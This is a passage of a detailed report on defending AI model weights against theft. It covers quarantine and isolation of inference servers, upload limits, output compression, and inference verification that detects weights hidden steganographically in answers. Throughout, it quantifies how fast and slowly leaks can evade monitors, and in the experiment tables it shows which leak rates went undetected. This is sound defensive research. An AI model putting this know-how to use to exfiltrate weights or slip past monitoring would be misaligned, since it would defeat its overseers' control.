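A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds low, but it applies to every test. If the system tests 10,000 servers once an hour:

10,000 × 24 ÷ 10,000 = 24 wrongful quarantines a day.

If each quarantined server is out of service for four hours, four of the 10,000 are unavailable at any moment, which is a negligible loss of computing power. The demand on staff time is more serious, since two hours of investigation per alarm comes to 48 hours of work a day. If a real theft happened once a year, the staff would see about 8,760 false alarms for each real one, and people who see that many false alarms start to close them without investigating them.

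NIST recommends tuning monitoring tools until false alarms and missed attacks are both at acceptable levels. To limit wrongful quarantines to one a month, the developer in this example would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 7 million. Raising the threshold achieves this but misses slower leaks. Another option is to quarantine a server only after it exceeds the threshold two hours in a row. This would reduce false alarms to less than one a year if the hours were independent, but high demand often continues into the next hour, so the real improvement would be smaller. A server leaking at the full capped rate could also send out another 4.5 gigabytes during the second hour.

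Developers can avoid much of this dilemma by responding mildly to weak evidence. They can tolerate far more false alarms if each one slows a server down for ten minutes instead of disconnecting it.

### Slowing, blocking and isolating

Blocking is a milder measure than quarantine. A firewall that blocks traffic drops particular packets, such as those to one destination, while the server keeps serving other customers. An intruder also keeps control of the server and access to the weights, and can look for another route. Quarantine cuts off the whole machine, on the assumption that it can no longer be trusted. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic says its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use points to a possible theft of weights, but does not mention isolating the machine.

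A staged response could look like this:

| Response | What happens | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | The server's rate falls to a tenth of its cap | Theft at a tenth of the speed |
| Block | The firewall drops traffic to one destination or account | Theft by another route |
| Isolate | The server loses all connections except the investigators' | Use of passwords and keys that the intruder copied from it |
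| Revoke credentials | Those passwords and keys stop working | Use of data that has already left |

The order of the steps can change with the evidence. A server that passes the fixed threshold within a minute should go straight to isolation, and its credentials should be disabled at the same time. A small excess in the cumulative sum justifies slowing the server while someone investigates. At a tenth of the cap, a thief gets 675 megabytes in 90 minutes, so there is time to investigate properly.

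### How a cloud provider isolates a server

AWS re:Post's *Support Automation Workflow (SAW) Runbook* describes a runbook, or scripted procedure, for isolating a suspect virtual server. The runbook first saves the server's firewall settings, then replaces them with rules that block all traffic except what the customer has chosen to allow. It can also make an image of the server for investigators. If the server belongs to a group that grows and shrinks with demand, the runbook puts it on standby, because the group might otherwise treat the isolated server as broken and delete it. The server stays intact and running, and a restore mode brings back the old settings.

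The AWS Security Blog's *Automate Amazon EC2 instance isolation by using tags* shows how to isolate a server automatically when one of its tags is changed. A monitoring system could change that tag when the server passes its data-volume threshold.

A thief with a long-running connection could still keep uploading after the control panel shows the server as isolated. AWS's *Source containment* warns that changing the firewall group blocks only future traffic and does not close connections the firewall is already tracking. Before applying the containment group, the runbook briefly moves the server into a group that admits all incoming traffic, probably to make the firewall stop tracking the open connections. The server is less protected during that step, which is a good reason to have a second firewall outside the server.

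AWS's *Remediating a potentially compromised Amazon EC2 instance* also refers customers to network-level rules for stopping traffic on existing connections. An answer in AWS re:Post's *How to isolate an EC2 instance?* suggests a rule that blocks all traffic to and from the server's subnet, the section of the network it shares with other machines. The answer also describes removing the whole network's routes to the internet, which it calls "a big hammer". Both measures also cut off machines that nobody suspects.

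By default, the runbook does a dry run, reporting what it would have done without changing anything. If a developer forgot to change that setting, the quarantine would report a transfer but not stop it. The developer can check for this by starting a large harmless transfer, triggering the quarantine and noting when the last byte leaves. The test also measures the delay, which can replace the assumed 90 seconds in the loss calculation.

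### Evidence and release

Switching off a suspect server would stop the theft but erase its memory, where the intruder's program may be running. Isolating the server preserves the memory for investigators, who have to copy it separately because a disk image doesn't include it. An inference server's memory also contains the weights, and its disk may too, so any copy investigators make could include the weights and needs the same protection as the original. AWS's runbook creates an unencrypted image as well as an encrypted one, which a developer would need to consider before using the runbook on such a server.

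NIST asks organisations to preserve the integrity and origin of the data they collect, and to record what investigators do. It also tells them to look for signs of the intruder on other likely targets, because an investigation confined to the first machine may leave the attack running elsewhere. Some organisations let an attacker continue in a controlled environment to learn more about the attack, but NIST warns that delaying containment in this way can be dangerous. The case for isolating first is very strong for a server with weights in its memory.

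Customers don't have to wait for the investigation, because inference servers are largely interchangeable. The developer can start a fresh server from a trusted image, load the weights from the store and leave the suspect machine isolated as long as necessary. NIST recommends checking a restored machine for signs of compromise and correcting the root cause before returning it to production. After an intrusion by a highly sophisticated attacker, the developer may even need to replace the hardware.

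The engineer who runs a server should not be able to release it from quarantine alone, since that engineer may be the thief. The two-person rule for firewall changes should also apply to releases, with the second person from a different team. Quarantine should not expire on a timer, because an intruder could wait for it to end. The server's byte counts should carry over after release, or a thief could collect another 112.5 megabytes each time somebody mistook a real alarm for a false one.

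AWS warns that its restore mode for quarantined servers may fail and leave a server in an inconsistent state. The saved firewall settings also need protection, because anyone who can edit them can give the released server a new outbound route.

### Automation, approval and provoked outages

Automatic quarantine lets software take a paid service offline. AWS cautions that its runbook can disrupt customers' workloads and needs extensive permissions, which could affect other systems. An attacker who cannot steal the model might instead use the quarantine system against the developer. Anyone who can make many servers send more data than usual, whether an insider or a group of customers, might get them disconnected. Repeated false alarms could also lead tired staff to raise the thresholds, which would make a later theft easier.

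Human approval guards against such outages but adds delay, and the bandwidth cap determines whether that delay is acceptable. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to respond, a server capped at 10 megabits a second loses 1.1 gigabytes, about 0.1% of the model. At 10 gigabits a second, it loses 1.1 terabytes, the entire model. Developers can therefore let people make most of the decisions if their caps are low, but otherwise have to rely on the software.

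NIST suggests that organisations consider automating some containment, including moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. It also recommends that staff be able to choose containment measures by hand, either instead or in addition, and notes that they can decide faster if the organisation has agreed its criteria beforehand. For some kinds of incident, it suggests considering whether to authorise cloud providers to contain them automatically, which is relevant to developers that rent their servers.

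Automatic isolation is the better choice for a single server, because a mistake does little harm when other servers can take over the work. A person should decide whether to disconnect a whole site, provided that the cap on the shared exit is low enough to give them time. The system also needs a limit on how many servers it may isolate without approval, say 100 an hour. When it reaches that limit, it should slow the shared exit and call the staff. If it only stopped isolating servers, a thief could overwhelm it by using more than 100.

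The developer must also decide what happens when the counting fails. A system that fails closed treats missing counts as an alarm and stops the traffic. One that fails open lets traffic continue, so an intruder who disables the monitor can work undetected. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, describes a setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-misuse filters for contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, along with the log of what the filters would have flagged. Those filters did not measure outbound volume, but a byte counter could also fail silently for a long time.

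If the exit closed as soon as the monitor stopped reporting, every monitor fault would cause an outage. A rate cap makes it safer to wait briefly before closing it. With the shared exit limited to 100 megabytes a second, at most 30 gigabytes, about 3% of the model, can leave during five minutes without counts. The developer could allow those five minutes for a backup monitor to take over, then close the exit if none has. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues similarly supplements the hardware cap with byte accounting and traffic analysis.

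### Thresholds that developers keep to themselves

Anthropic has not said how much outbound data sets off its controls. Its 2025 announcement says only that the company aims to eventually set rate limits so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. Its February 2026 risk report lists egress bandwidth controls and automated anomaly detection, without numbers. The August report still lists the bandwidth limits among ten security controls. According to ai.rud.is, it redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. The draft SL5 standard also gives no number, and tells each organisation to set its limits based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

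Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company redacts some material partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Other developers have the same reason to keep their thresholds private, since a thief who knows the threshold is 100 megabytes an hour can stay under it by sending 90.

Keeping the thresholds secret gives less protection against insiders, because the engineers who maintain the system know them or can look them up. A developer should therefore choose thresholds that would still work if the thief knew them. The total data that could leave the fleet without an alarm over the months in which the model is worth stealing would have to be smaller than the model. Outsiders can't check whether a developer meets that condition without seeing its thresholds, fleet size and measured delay before cut-off.

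## Calculations of how long theft takes under an upload limit

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's 2024 post on upload limits, argued for a fleet-wide cap that would hold even if an attacker controlled every inference server. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) give the simplest form of the principle in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*: if 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, however they got in.

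Customers' answers have to leave too, so the argument depends on how the total text a model writes compares in size with its weights.

### A book for everyone on Earth

Greenblatt expects a developer's best model to generate at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens as it was trained on, and perhaps far fewer, because a developer planning to generate more would probably do better to spend more on training. He combines this estimate with the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule of thumb that a training budget produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would then train on 20 trillion tokens.

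If that model also wrote 20 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, it would send out 40 terabytes, forty times its own size at 8 bits per parameter. Greenblatt hoped that compression might reduce text to 0.1 bits per token, which would shrink the same output to 0.25 terabytes, a quarter of the model's size.

His worked example is GPT-6, which did not yet exist. He guessed that its weights would take up 100 terabytes, and supposed that it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people:

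8,000,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.1 bits ÷ 8 = 10 terabytes,

or a tenth of the weights. Greenblatt put the chance at about 25% that a limit of this kind could, fairly cheaply, leave attackers no way to take the weights except by getting past the building's physical security. He gave 60% to the weaker claim that compressing output and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without a guarantee. He also wrote that he was not a security expert, so these are one thoughtful person's guesses.

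### Sending less data out

Greenblatt's compression scheme uses a second, weaker model whose loss the developer could accept. One copy runs inside the protected zone and another outside it, and both predict each next token of the answer. Sending a token to which the weak model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and almost nothing at a probability near 100%. To average 0.1 bits per token, the weak model would have to consistently give the right token a probability of about 93%.

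Experiments so far have fallen well short of 0.1 bits a token. In a small test included in Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit a token on answers generated without randomness, and Greenblatt considers 0.1 unlikely without further measures. Rinberg and colleagues compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their size with an ordinary small model and to about 9% with versions tuned to the topic. They count an uncompressed token as roughly 15 bits, so the better result is about 1.4 bits a token. At that rate the 8 billion books take up 140 terabytes, and the example that worked easily at 0.1 bits no longer works.

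Answers can be compressed further if their wording is allowed to change. Asking the strong model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compression reduced answers to maths problems to between 3% and 4% of their original size. In a more extreme scheme, a small model outside the zone drafts the answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the strong model sends back only the replies. This recovered between 23% and 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of that gain did not come from the strong model. Another drawback is that customers who paid for the strong model would, in effect, be reading the small model's answers.

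Even lossless compression can fail in practice, because the two copies of the weak model must make exactly the same predictions. A tiny numerical difference between machines can garble the rest of the message.

*Text compression can help secure model weights* converts these ratios into the time a theft would take. If a model is 1 terabyte and its service sends out 1 terabyte of text a day, a thief needs one day to upload the weights under a limit set at normal traffic. Ordinary compression of the text raises that to five days, and topic-tuned compression raises it to ten. For maths and coding answers, the estimate is ten days with compression alone and twenty days with short rewrites.

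Some data doesn't have to leave the data centre. The customer already has the prompt, so the server doesn't have to send it back. A model that writes several drafts can send only the chosen one, and its hidden reasoning can stay inside unless a monitor flags it for review. Greenblatt would also give researchers who use the model heavily a neighbouring data centre with its own upload limit, since much of their data never has to go further. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the strongest model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and less capable models elsewhere in the developer's network would carry it out.

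### Size divided by rate

Where total output exceeds the weights, a limit can still slow the theft. The time it takes is

T = S ÷ r,

where S is the size of the weights in bits and r is the outbound rate, in bits per second, that the thief can use. A 1-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. At 10 megabits a second,

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days.

| Rate the thief can use | Data sent in a day | Time to remove 1 terabyte |
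|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 108 terabytes | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 108 gigabytes | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 10.8 gigabytes | 93 days |

The upload rate in the middle row is close to what one busy machine needs for legitimate work. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, must communicate at about 1.4 megabytes (11 megabits) a second. The paper studies network limits for a different purpose, which is to let a developer prove that it is not training new models. At 8 bits per parameter, a thief using that whole connection could copy the model in about five and a half days. If the thief used a hundred such machines, each with its own limit, the theft would take about 80 minutes, so r has to be the total across every exit.

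A thief can rarely use the whole limit, because customers would complain if their answers stopped arriving or turned into nonsense. If R is the limit and f is the share of it that the thief can use, the rate of theft is r = f × R. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls at most 0.2% of a service's daily users and can hide stolen data in at most a tenth of what those users receive, which makes f 1/5,000. At that share, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends 1 terabyte a day would take nearly 14 years, compared with one day if the thief could use everything the service sends.

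The difference between one day and 14 years comes entirely from two assumed fractions, so I wouldn't trust either estimate without knowing how well a developer monitors its traffic.

 Inference verification, which rechecks a sample of the answers, is an attempt to hold f down by measurement.

Thiergart and colleagues propose also using the formula in reverse, so that a developer chooses how long a theft must take and derives the limit from that. For the theft of a 1-terabyte model to take a year, assuming the thief can use the whole connection, the limit would have to be 32 kilobytes a second. That is about eight ordinary answers a second, which would be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot.

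### Leaks that last minutes, weeks or years

The rows of the table roughly match the three leak speeds that Rinberg and colleagues distinguished in 2025: fast (over before anyone can react), intermediate (days or weeks) and slow (months or years). In a reply to comments on *Text compression can help secure model weights*, Roy Rinberg writes that the upload limit turns a fast leak into an intermediate one, and that monitoring then turns it into a slow one by forcing the thief to steal more slowly.

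Slowing a theft does little good unless someone is monitoring for it. Brown and colleagues calculate the chance that a theft finishes undetected as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is now in days. At their value for p, 0.1%, a 93-day theft succeeds 91% of the time. If p were 5%, the same theft would succeed less than 1% of the time, and a 9.3-day theft 62% of the time. The formula holds p constant, but real detection rates surely vary with how much the thief takes.

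Rinberg gives a two-year leak as an example of one too slow to matter, since newer models would be meaningfully different by then. The developer may also retire the model partway through the theft, leaving the thief with only part of the file. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial file is worth far less than a complete one.

This reasoning applies better to a commercial rival than to someone who wants the model for a weapon. A model that can help with a dangerous task today will still be able to in two years, so delaying its theft reduces the danger only if freely available models can do the same by then or society has better defences. A developer that fears misuse should therefore aim for a longer theft time than one that fears competition.

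### More output, and models of every size

Output has grown faster than Greenblatt's example allowed for. A reader commenting on *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimated that Google's models wrote about 100 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, assuming that a tenth of the tokens they processed were output. At that rate, Google alone would write a book for everyone on Earth in eight months. The same reader put large models at 1 to 10 terabytes, below Greenblatt's guess of 100, and the text leaving each data centre at 1 to 10 terabytes a day. If those rough figures are right, stealing the weights under an upload limit without text compression would take about a day in the worst case.

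A service that sends images, audio or video needs a higher upload limit, which makes theft much faster. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. One image adds 1.5 megabytes, half an hour of speech adds 29 megabytes, and half an hour of video adds 1.1 gigabytes. A text service might have a limit under which theft takes 93 days. If it starts sending each user one image a day and raises the limit to match, theft would take less than two days.

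The load on a single machine is different because video takes so long to generate. In small tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, image generation produced the heaviest sustained traffic, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second, while video left long gaps between bursts. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model's weights from those that assemble the finished output for users, so that the tight limit has to allow for only text. The image and video models would still be behind a looser limit, and attackers may want to steal them too.

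Smaller models take less time to steal. Greenblatt later wrote that his strategy looked somewhat less compelling because OpenAI and others had moved towards smaller models that do more reasoning before they answer. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, uploading such a model at 10 megabits a second would take 22 hours. He thought this weakened his argument only to a limited extent, since users don't usually need to see the reasoning, and a model that does more reasoning per word sent may use more computing power per word than the original GPT-4 did.

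One reviewer of the post replied that the shift to small models was a one-off and that models would grow again from 2026. The largest models have grown, with Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. But developers also sell small models, and Greenblatt had already conceded that cheap, heavily used models suit his scheme less well. The hardest case may be an adapter, a small file of private changes to a public model. *Text compression can help secure model weights* gives the example of a 100-megabyte adapter on a system that sends out 1 gigabyte a day, where theft could take as little as 2.4 hours.

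The same reviewer thought that upload limits might raise a developer from SL2 to SL4 in one step, which seems too generous. A limit addresses only one way of stealing the weights, and SL4 requires a system to withstand state hackers who may try others. Greenblatt himself lists physical theft among the remaining dangers, along with intruders who run the model on the developer's own machines without taking the weights.

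### A margin for smaller copies

The formula should use the size of the file that the thief sends. Brown and colleagues report that weights can be made smaller than the served file by a factor of 16 or more. At a factor of 16, the 9.3 days in the table become 14 hours, so upload limits need a margin.

That figure is sensible for planning, though probably pessimistic for many models. The factor is measured from 16 bits per parameter, so if a developer already serves its model at 8 bits, the remaining factor is half as large and the theft would take 28 hours. The full task tests also covered only models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the loss of quality varied. On a broad test of knowledge, the smaller model's score fell from 56.5% to 54.9% at close to the headline factor. The larger model's score fell from 70.5% to between 65.5% and 48.5%, even though its files had shrunk less. The two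 tests had different set-ups, so they can't show how well a model with a trillion parameters would keep its quality.

Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to make its weights harder to shrink, but gained only 3% to 10%, far too little to restore the margin. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. If a stolen copy turns up, the developer can prove where it came from and learn which data centre or server to investigate. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip, and the full signature survived a round of further training, but the researchers did not test whether it would survive deliberate attempts to remove it. The developer also needs the stolen weights to read the mark, so a thief who runs the model in private may never be traced.

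## Experiments on detecting weights hidden in model output

A thief who controls an inference server can hide pieces of the weights inside answers to customers, a form of steganography. The firewall and the gateway let these answers through because each one goes to a permitted destination, has the right format and matches an open request. Volume alarms don't go off either if the answers are no longer than usual. An upload limit slows this kind of theft but doesn't distinguish stolen data from ordinary text.

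The more freely a thief can choose the words of an answer, the more data the answer can hide. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of up to about 200,000, so a server that ignored the model and chose tokens only to carry data could send more than 17 bits with each one. A customer or a crude filter would notice the resulting gibberish. A thief who keeps the text natural has much less freedom, but always has some, because most sentences have several reasonable wordings.

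### Filters for unnatural text

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes running a small language model over everything that leaves the data centre. The model measures perplexity, which is high when the next word is hard to predict. Weights crudely converted into text look random, so the filter would flag them. The filter can make many mistakes and still be useful alongside an upload limit. If it wrongly flagged 100 megabytes of legitimate text a day, and the developer let through only that much flagged text daily, a thief limited to that amount would need 20,000 days to send a 2-terabyte model.

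A commenter objected that a thief who controls the choice of words can hide data in natural-looking text. The commenter preferred a cap on compressed output, because text predictable enough to pass the filter can also be compressed, and the cap limits the number of bits regardless of what they contain. Karvonen replied that a filter still helps against an intruder who controls only some of the machines, and that text must carry less hidden data to look natural. Neither side had run experiments.

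The objection seems right about a thief who controls the whole data centre, but even that thief would have to give up most of the 17 bits per token to get past a filter that takes little compute. Compression tests by Rinberg and colleagues shrank chatbot conversations to about 1.4 bits per token at best, which roughly indicates how much free choice natural text contains.

Filters based on averages are also easy to fool. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, degraded Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, by storing its numbers at lower precision. They then adjusted the randomness of its word choice until its text was, on average, as predictable as the intact model's. Detectors that relied on this average did little better than chance. The test involved no hidden data, but a thief could presumably match an average too. The predictability of text with no hidden data also varies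 by subject. A correct list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than one of random numbers, so no single threshold suits both.

### Checking an answer against its random seed

Inference verification sets a stricter test than natural-looking text: the answer must be the one that the model would have produced.

Language models choose their words partly at random, which seems to rule out such a check. But the randomness comes from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues describe the procedure that most modern inference software uses. For each candidate token i, the model computes a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

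chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

Suppose T is 1 and the model gives "big" a score of 5.0 and "large" a score of 4.6. If the seed produces 0.2 for "big" and 1.1 for "large", the totals are 5.2 and 5.7, so an honest server sends "large". A trusted machine with the same weights, request and seed gets the same totals. If the log shows that the server sent "big", the trusted machine records a mismatch with a gap of 0.5.

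The trusted machine reads the request and the logged answer together and computes the scores for every position in one pass. This typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as writing the answer again would. The machine computes the scores for each word from the words the server actually sent before it, so one harmless difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. If the machine wrote its own answer, it might write "the cat sat beside" where the server sent "the cat sat on", and the two answers would then continue differently.

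In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where a token differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives, which leaves a thief very little room to hide weights in the choice of token.

The same researchers considered two other ways to check a server's work. A cryptographic proof that the server ran the right computation would give the strongest guarantee, but one system they cite needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Comparing short fingerprints of the model's internal state takes much less computation, and it detected a low-precision copy of a model within two tokens. However, it can't detect hidden data, because a server can compute valid fingerprints for any text, including text that a thief chose.

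### From the log to an alarm

The scheme that Rinberg and colleagues proposed in November 2025 works in four steps:

1. The gateway logs every request and answer, along with the seed, the model release and the version of the code.
2. A private random process selects some of the logged answers.
3. A trusted verification server recomputes them and scores how far each token departs from the expected one.
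4. Software combines the scores by customer account, server or period, and alerts the security team if they pass a threshold.

The verifier needs to check only a small random sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The required sample size doesn't grow with the size of the service. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification chip for every 200,000 inference chips would be enough. That is probably optimistic for subtle leaks, because sampling an altered answer helps only if the verifier can distinguish it from an unaltered one.

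Combining the scores is harder than computing them. As with byte counts, the right grouping depends on how the thief spreads the data over accounts and servers. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of grouping to each developer.

They also suggest several responses to an alarm. The developer can slow down the account, isolate the server or contact the customer, who may have an unusual but legitimate use. To protect privacy, the software can count suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, so that staff read conversations only when a count is high. A stricter option is to hold each answer until the verifier passes it, and generate a new one if it fails. This could stop a leak instead of just detecting it, but every customer would have to wait for the check.

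### Why honest servers sometimes fail the check

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions for every token, and different chips and programs do them in different orders.

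The order of the additions also depends on other customers' requests. Servers process many requests together in batches, and Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* that the size of the batch can change the order. Mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network process each token, can amplify the resulting differences because a tiny change may send a token to a different part.

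Most of these errors change nothing because the winning token is usually well ahead, but they matter when two tokens nearly tie. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points on the map had only one continuation. The figure was 99.8% when they repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B on their own machines, so most of the noise in the OpenAI test probably came from running on a busy shared service.

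Developers could try to remove the noise. Gond and colleagues note that switching off batching makes a service much slower, while programs that give the same result for any batch size must be specially written and add a fixed overhead. Rinberg and colleagues put the overhead of fully repeatable inference at about 60% in late 2025. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that many inference systems already give identical results if the hardware, programs and batch size stay the same. A developer that logged these details could rerun the inference under the same conditions and treat any mismatch as suspicious. It would still need the log and the verification server.

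Differences in settings can also cause false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, and two of those that diverged from the reference were using an older template for formatting conversations. An honest server would also look compromised if the verifier's template were outdated.

The main experiments in *DiFR* tested how well the method separates such noise from real faults. It detected a copy of the model stored at 4-bit precision within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000. The test most like a slow leak used a faulty program that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's probabilities and chose at random between its top two candidates. With Qwen3-30B, Alibaba's mixture-of-experts model, the average score missed this fault when the honest comparison data came from several types of hardware. A score that counted only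 rare, large deviations caught it with 10,000 tokens. The average score also caught it when the verifier used the same chips and software as the server, which gives developers a good reason to match the two.

*DiFR* also gives developers a commercial reason to adopt verification. It cites a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Recomputing a sample of answers could reveal such faults, which would make verification useful even if nobody tried to steal the weights.

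### What the scheme takes on trust

An intruder who controls the verification server can make it approve anything. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving the server simple code that rarely changes and its own team of administrators. It can be slow and almost completely cut off from other machines, since it doesn't serve customers. It holds a copy of the weights but needs to send out only its verdicts, so its upload limit can be tiny.

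The scheme depends on the complete, unalterable log at the gateway and on choosing at random which answers to check. A thief who could predict which answers would be checked would hide the stolen data only in the others.

The thief also must not control the seeds, because someone who can choose them can influence the answers without causing any mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues' description of the attacker allows outside accomplices to set the seeds, but their detailed assumptions forbid it. A developer should follow the stricter assumption and not let customers set seeds.

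The scheme covers only the content of the answers. It does not protect against someone who sends information through the timing of messages, steals a drive, or copies the weights from a backup or an engineer's laptop. Sending answers at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths would reduce how much information a thief can send through timing and size.

Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation. In this method, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Both groups expect verification to work with speculative decoding if the server records how it chose each token. But some versions accept any sufficiently likely proposal, which would give a thief more room to hide weights in the output.

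### Less than half a percent of the capacity

Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much data any thief could send without failing the check. They did not test particular attacks, because a capable thief might invent a better one. At each position in an answer, the verifier would accept a certain set of tokens. A thief conveys nothing if the set contains one token, at most 1 bit if it contains two, and at most 3 bits if it contains eight. The limit for a whole answer is the sum of the limits at each position.

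They estimated the ceiling from honest answers by four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 real chatbot prompts with up to 500 tokens, and the verifier calculated how likely ordinary numerical noise was to produce each token. This score was not reliable enough alone, since about 0.1% of Qwen3-30B's honest tokens received the worst possible score. The researchers therefore also checked whether a token was among the model's top candidates. They classed tokens with good scores as safe. They classed those with bad scores as "suspicious" if they were among the top candidates and "dangerous" if they were not.

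For Qwen3-30B, the verifier limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the channel's maximum capacity. This makes a theft more than 200 times slower, so one that would have taken two days would take over a year. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the protection only slightly.

The paper is less clear about false alarms. Its abstract puts them below 0.01%, but the results section shows the rate only as a curve, and the discussion describes it as "minimal". The rate covers only honest tokens that the verifier classes as dangerous and leaves out those it classes as merely suspicious. With at most 250,000 tokens per model, 0.01% is at most 25 tokens, a small number for such a precise claim.

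The 200-fold slowdown also depends on a high baseline, the maximum of about 17 bits per token that a thief could send as gibberish. Verification cuts this to half a percent, or about 0.09 bits. A thief who already had to get past a text filter might have had only 1.4 bits per token to use. Verification would slow that thief about sixteenfold, which is still valuable but would turn two days into a month.

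The ceiling, however, assumes that the thief has an outside accomplice who knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit for an accomplice who doesn't know the seed. In their experiments, about 2% of positions allowed a choice, usually between two tokens, which gives roughly 0.02 bits per token. They caution that a thief might find prompts that allow more choices.

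### Adding up evidence across answers

A thief who leaks weights slowly may leave too little evidence in any single answer to be detected. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, developed a test that accumulates evidence across answers, much as a cumulative sum does for traffic volume. The test has less than a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

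Simply counting mismatches would not work, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. The gap between the top two tokens' scores is more informative. Honest servers disagreed with the verifier 10% to 40% of the time when the top two tokens were almost tied, but less than 0.1% of the time when the top token was far ahead.

The monitor therefore records whether each answer contains a mismatch above a certain size. It keeps an evidence score that starts at 1, and after every answer it multiplies the score by

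1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 if it didn't. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets using earlier answers only. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. For an honest server with mismatches in 10% of answers, the average factor is

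0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to rise. A theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance of it ever reaching 200 to 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The monitor raises the alarm at 200. Another 0.5% covers the risk that q is too low, which gives the 1% limit. In practice the monitor runs seven versions of the test, each with a different minimum gap, and averages their scores.

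The researchers tried the test on four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 250 honest answers per model for calibration. For each experiment, they created 1,000 simulated streams by drawing 250 answers at random from a second set. No honest stream set off the alarm. The first attacker didn't know the seed and hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits in each token. The monitor caught this attacker in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

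The second attacker knew the seed and could make the mismatches look more like ordinary noise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this attacker at three speeds:

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits a token: 0% caught | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
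| Qwen3-30B | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The percentages are the share of streams in which the alarm went off within 250 answers. Even the honest answers from the two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B, had more large mismatches, which made the attacker harder to detect. The researchers suspect that the mixture-of-experts design is responsible, but four models with different software are too few to show it. If they are right, the problem is important because many of the largest models have this design.

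Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues as an immediate alarm, triggered by the first dangerous token. It flagged between 98% and 100% of the honest streams. It missed the first attacker completely, because the altered tokens were still among the model's top candidates and counted only as suspicious.

This is consistent with the earlier paper, which didn't propose an immediate alarm. Each set of 250 honest answers contained 52,000 to 112,000 tokens, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would produce about five to eleven false alarms per set.

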